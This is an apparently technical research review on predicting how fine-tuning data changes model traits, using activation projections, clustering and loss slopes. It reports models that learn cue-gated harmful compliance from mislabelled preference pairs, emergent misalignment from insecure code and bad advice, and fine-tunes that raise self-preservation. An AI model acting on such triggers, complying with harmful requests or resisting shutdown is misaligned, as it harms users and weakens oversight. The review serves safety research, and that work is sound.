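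Suppose the model can learn a push of size a + bc along the trait direction, where a is the constant part, b is the strength of a gate, and c is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If training fits this push to the examples' scores, dataset A gives a = 1 and leaves b at 0, because the cue never appears in it. Dataset B gives a = 0 and b = 5.

| Test prompts | Forecast for both datasets | Average push after dataset A | Average push after dataset B |
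|---|---|---|---|
| None contain the cue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% contain the cue | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20% contain the cue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All contain the cue | 1 | 1 | 5 |

For dataset B, the forecast is right on average only if the cue is as common in the test as in training, and even then it is wrong for every individual prompt.

The error also depends on when training stops. Suppose a and b both start at 0 and training reduces the squared gap between the push and the score. The first small step raises a by the same amount for both datasets, because that step depends only on the average score. After that, the zero-scoring examples in dataset B penalise the general push. With very small steps, a rises to about 0.69 and then falls toward 0, while b climbs to 5. In this toy model, the forecast for ordinary prompts is roughly right early in training and wrong later, but the studies of long runs don't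 show whether real fine-tunes behave the same way.

A researcher could tell the two datasets apart by grouping the prompts by topic or by the similarity of their activations, then reporting the size and average score of each group. Every group in dataset A would average +1, while in dataset B one group with a fifth of the data would average +5 and the rest would average 0.

A histogram of the scores is easier to make, but it can't show whether the high-scoring examples share a cue. In a third dataset, the 20 percent of examples that score +5 might have nothing in common. Its histogram would match dataset B's, but a gate would have no cue to respond to, so the best general fit would be a = 1, as for dataset A. Clustering can also fail if the groups don't separate examples that have the cue from those that don't. If a fifth of each group mentions fish, every group will average +1 and dataset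 B will look harmless.

Behavioural experiments give good evidence that training can produce this pattern. The poisonous fish recipes and the insecure-code mixtures both confined the harmful examples to one context, and the models misbehaved mostly when a prompt resembled that context. But Dubiński and colleagues didn't project those datasets onto a trait direction, so we don't know how wrong the forecasts would have been.

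### Clustering real training data

Xiao and Aranguri used clustering to find out what a model was learning from a real dataset. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after preference training.

For each test prompt, they ran the earlier and later models' responses through the earlier model and took the difference between their average activations, which gave the direction in which the model's behaviour had changed on that prompt. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation difference between the accepted and rejected responses in every training pair, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns.

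In one cluster, the model had learned to put section titles in bold, and in another, to give longer replies to short greetings. In a third, the later model complied with harmful requests that the earlier one had refused. The matching training pairs were mislabelled, with the compliant response accepted and the refusal rejected. A fourth cluster contained correctly labelled pairs, which pushed against compliance on the same prompts. In an average over the whole dataset, these two groups of pairs would have partly cancelled out.

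Xiao and Aranguri examined the harmful cluster and found that the model usually refused a harmful request on its own but sometimes complied if the request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, it complied 7.6 percent of the time. A safety test with only plain harmful requests would have missed most of this.

They built a direction for the behaviour from 150 other prompts and ranked all the training pairs by cosine similarity to it. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with LESS, which compares the gradients that examples produce, and with a language model that judged how toxic each response was. They removed the top-ranked pairs, retrained the model and measured how often it complied.

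| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Estimated cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | – |
| Activation direction | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | $30 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | $320 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | $500 |

The activation method was the worst of the three at 3,000 pairs and the best at 30,000. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7 and 8.2 percent, so retraining alone may shift the result by a point or more. The differences at 12,000 pairs and the activation method's lead over the judge at 30,000 are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The activation method's low cost is a clearer advantage.

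Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs worked even better, cutting compliance to 1.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when LESS chose the pairs. But with 12,000 pairs, compliance was 6.3 percent using the activation method and 2.6 percent using LESS. Swapping the responses in 30,000 pairs also lowered scores on grade-school mathematics from 72.5 to about 68 percent, whichever method chose the pairs.

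Xiao and Aranguri also tested whether averaging the 150 behaviour vectors had lost useful detail. Instead of using the average, they ranked each training pair by its best match to any one of the vectors. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen this way left compliance at 4.5 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the averaged direction, so averaging helped. The individual vectors were better for identifying bad sources. Removing all the data from the four language models whose responses ranked highest left compliance at 1.2 percent, compared with 2.3 percent when the sources were chosen using the averaged direction.

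These retraining tests are strong causal evidence for one behaviour in one model family. They are weaker evidence for forecasting, because the direction came from the misbehaviour itself and because Xiao and Aranguri ranked individual examples instead of averaging over the dataset.

Even a high score along this direction couldn't have shown which requests would elicit the behaviour. When Xiao and Aranguri added the direction to the earlier model, compliance rose from 0 to 29 percent on harmful requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on those without one.

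### Checking the trait direction

Forecasts with an ordinary trait direction can also succeed. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that data written in an evil character shifted activations along an "evil" direction more than data containing incorrect advice did, and produced stronger evil behaviour after fine-tuning. This agrees with the forecast, but the paper measured the shift by comparing fine-tuned and base-model responses, so it is closer to monitoring a fine-tune than to predicting one. The obvious match between the trait and the data also helped.

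A trait direction is more doubtful when the activation differences used to build it point in different directions, since Braun found that such vectors steer less reliably. The cosine similarity between each difference and the final vector measures how closely they align. Suppose two pairs of responses give the differences (1, 5) and (1, −5). The final vector is their average, (1, 0), but each difference has a cosine of only about 0.20 with it. If both pairs had given (1, 0), the average would be the same, but each cosine would be 1.

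Steering was also less reliable when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped more along the steering direction. Braun's explanation is that a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours.

The same example shows a weakness in scoring the training data. The differences (1, 5) and (1, −5) both score +1 along the direction (1, 0), even though most of each difference lies along the other axis. Training on those examples might teach the model two unrelated things in addition to the trait. A dataset of many independent facts is an extreme case, because a shared tone could give every example the same score while the facts went unmeasured.

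Braun's evidence is about steering. Testing whether low agreement also makes forecasts less accurate would require fine-tuning on many datasets with similar average scores but different levels of agreement.

### Traits that the data doesn't target

Fine-tuning for one trait usually changes others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues measured these changes, which they call spillover, for 24 traits, including power-seeking, agreeableness and caring about the user. They worked with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. For each trait, they trained a LoRA on 50 responses that displayed it, then had a judge model score the result on all 24.

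They then compared ways to predict which traits would rise or fall. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the spillover from supervised training. A perfect forecast of the order would score 1.

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Spillover from the same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Spillover from a system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
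| Spillover from reinforcement learning on the trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by the language model Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Changes after training on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Spillover in the reverse direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

The results of putting eight examples of the trait in the prompt had a correlation of 0.67 with training spillover for the base version of Qwen, but 0.16 for the instruction-tuned version.

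Hunter and colleagues' results provide a useful baseline for projection-based prediction, though they didn't test it. The average spillover from other traits has a correlation of 0.58, even though it doesn't use the dataset in question. A projection method that does no better may reflect only how the model responds to fine-tuning in general.

Much of that general response is a return toward the base model. Qwen3.5-9B's average change across traits had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between its base and instruction-tuned versions. For example, the model became more likely to claim sentience, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. Training on neutral datasets, designed to bring out no particular trait, moved all three in the same direction, but less.

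Some side effects were harder to predict. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, and training on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Projecting the cooperation data only onto a direction for cooperation would not have revealed the increase in harmful compliance. Projecting it onto a direction for harmful compliance might have, especially if some of the 50 responses already showed signs of that trait. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that natural responses carry cues about many traits.

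They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, but the agreement between models suggests that the larger effects aren't just noise.

#### The drift that fine-tunes share

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues also measured activations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately for each of 24 traits and averaged each model's activation drift over 50 neutral prompts. About 52 percent of each average drift's length lay along one axis shared by all the fine-tunes. All 276 pairs of average drifts had positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84.

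The shared axis makes different fine-tunes look more alike than they are. If two drifts of length 1 each have a component of 0.52 along it, the axis alone adds 0.52², or about 0.27, to their cosine similarity. If a trait direction has a positive component along the shared axis, every fine-tune will also seem to raise that trait a little, whatever its data contained.

However, the shared axis isn't large enough to hide exact opposites. If two such drifts pointed in opposite directions apart from this axis, their remaining components would contribute −0.73 to the cosine, for a total of −0.46, and no pair came close to that. Even after Hunter and colleagues removed the axis, traits that behaved as opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in activation space than randomly chosen pairs.

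This counts against the idea that opposite behaviours are movements in opposite directions along one line. But neutral prompts may not bring out the difference, so the evidence isn't decisive. For example, a caring model and an acquisitive one might process a question about the weather in much the same way. A better test would be to train one set of models toward a trait and another set away from it, then measure drift on prompts where the trait matters.

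### Whether training follows the push

A projection measures where the training responses lie, but training changes the weights only in ways that reduce the loss. Drake and Eberstadt therefore measured whether a push along their misalignment direction v would make the training responses easier to fit. They added αv to the activations h and calculated how fast the training loss L changed:

slope = dL(h + αv)/dα at α = 0.

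A negative slope means a small push along v makes the training responses more probable. If you trained a constant vector at that layer, starting from zero, this slope would set the size of the first step along v.

Before fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's slope along the misalignment direction was −0.52 on insecure code, compared with about 0 along a random direction. This fits the account of the misalignment direction as an easy way to learn insecure code. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70 percent as steep, and training on secure code caused almost no misalignment. The slope before training also can't be used to predict differences between training methods, because it is the same for a LoRA, which moved the model toward the misalignment direction, and for full fine-tuning, which moved it slightly the other way.

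Drake and Eberstadt obtained a better ranking by measuring the slope in models that they had already fully fine-tuned.

| Training data | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slopes put all four datasets in the right order. Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a useless measure would do so by chance about 4 percent of the time. Drake and Eberstadt also tried two other measures, openness of harm and a geometric distance. If all three measures were useless and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would give the right order would be about 12 percent.

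They trained only one model per dataset for most of this comparison, and they call the result tentative. One result from the 7-billion-parameter model also fits the ranking poorly. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 24 percent of the time, but its slope was only 0.013. Slopes from models of different sizes aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't refute the ranking, but it suggests that a small slope can't rule out misalignment.

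A slope that can only be calculated from the finished model can't forecast the result of training, and by then it is simpler to ask the model the test questions. To turn the measure into a forecast, researchers would need to settle on a procedure for calculating it before training, or early in a run, and then test it on perhaps 20 or 30 new datasets.

Training can also fail to teach a trait that its data shows. In 10 of Hunter and colleagues' 72 supervised runs meant to raise a trait, the trait didn't rise by even 0.2 standard deviations. Some of these failures aren't surprising, because an instruction-tuned model may already be about as agreeable and caring as the judge's scale allows. Subtracting the base model's own responses should give such data a low score, so the forecast might well be right. The neuroticism runs failed in all three models, which is more interesting, but without the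 projections we can't tell whether the forecast would have been wrong.

### Whether the change reaches other prompts

The projection score doesn't take the test questions into account, so it can't be used to predict which ones the fine-tune will affect. For the models in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, results varied a good deal between questions. The average harmlessness score after fine-tuning could be 73 on one question and 99 on another.

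The researchers tested whether overlap between the training and evaluation prompts could explain part of this variation. They ran both sets of prompts, without responses, through the model before fine-tuning. They subtracted the training prompts' average activation from both sets, then found the main directions along which the training prompts' activations varied. For each evaluation prompt, they calculated what fraction of its activation's length lay in those directions. If an evaluation prompt's activation is (3, 4) after the subtraction and the training prompts vary mainly along the first axis, the fraction is 3/5, or 0.6.

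Evaluation prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts had activation drifts more like theirs, measured at the last prompt token. We would expect this if a weight change affects inputs in proportion to their resemblance to the training inputs. The evidence is correlational, comes from LoRA fine-tunes, and concerns the direction of the drift, not whether the answers became harmful. Two prompts could drift in the same direction and still lead to different answers.

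A second analysis, which did concern the answers, used a statistical model to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from each evaluation prompt's activations before it. The model could explain 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores, so some of the differences between questions are predictable in advance. But the researchers fitted the statistical model to scores from fine-tuned models, so using it on new data would require some completed fine-tuning runs.

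Mukherjee and colleagues, in their work on persona generalisation, forecast behaviour in new contexts from behaviour alone. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. The two rates were related by

Φ⁻¹(rate in new domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in training domain),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. With α = −1 and β = 0.63, for example, a rate of 50 percent in the training domain predicts 16 percent in the new one, and a rate of 84 percent predicts 36 percent.

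For most pairs of domains, one line described all five models well, across different learning rates, amounts of data and lengths of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. This method can't screen data before training, because it requires the new model's rate in the training domain and a line fitted to earlier runs. But someone who has tested a model in one domain can use it to estimate the risk in another.

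They also found that fine-tuning different layers on the same data can change how the model generalises. The slope β for unsafe advice about do-it-yourself projects was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The later layers gave a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons of unsafe behaviour. A projection score calculated before training would be the same whichever layers they trained.

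Depth made little difference to sycophancy, which spread to new domains about as strongly as it appeared in the training domain. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also mattered little for unsafe advice, changing the slope by at most 0.13 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These experiments didn't include insecure code, so they don't contradict the sign reversal that Drake and Eberstadt saw there.

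### Expected errors

The table lists the error to expect from a single average score. Few of these studies compared projection scores with fine-tuning outcomes, so most of the evidence comes from behaviour, steering or attribution.

| Property of the data or training | Expected error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The changed behaviour isn't among the measured traits | The forecast misses it | Strong: follows from the method, and Xiao and Aranguri found an unanticipated harmful behaviour in a real model |
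| High-scoring examples share a cue | Too high for ordinary prompts, too low for prompts with the cue | Strong for behaviour, from Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, but they didn't measure projections |
| Groups of examples push in opposite directions | A score near zero hides both effects | Moderate: Xiao and Aranguri found two such groups, but didn't test the average |
| Activation differences disagree in direction | The trait direction is unreliable, and the score misses what else the data teaches | Moderate for steering, from Braun's 36 datasets; untested for fine-tuning |
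| Many independent facts | The score reflects shared tone or topic, not the facts | Indirect: a simplified model and tests of LoRA capacity |
| Almost any fine-tuning, even on neutral data | Traits change more than the score suggests | Moderate: three models from Hunter and colleagues, with one run for most conditions |
| Full fine-tuning on insecure code | Wrong sign, if the score predicts more misalignment | Good for one 32-billion-parameter model, with four seeds from Drake and Eberstadt; not general |
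| Training only the later layers | Too much unsafe behaviour predicted in new domains | Good: 48 of 50 comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues; no such effect for sycophancy |
| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised training | Wrong side effects, if the forecast relies on supervised runs | Moderate: a correlation of 0.42 between the two methods' spillover |
| Test prompts unlike the training prompts | Probably too much change predicted | Weak to moderate: correlations in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* |
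| A much longer run | Unclear; a general push may give way to a conditional one | Weak: the toy model above, and no direct test on successive checkpoints |
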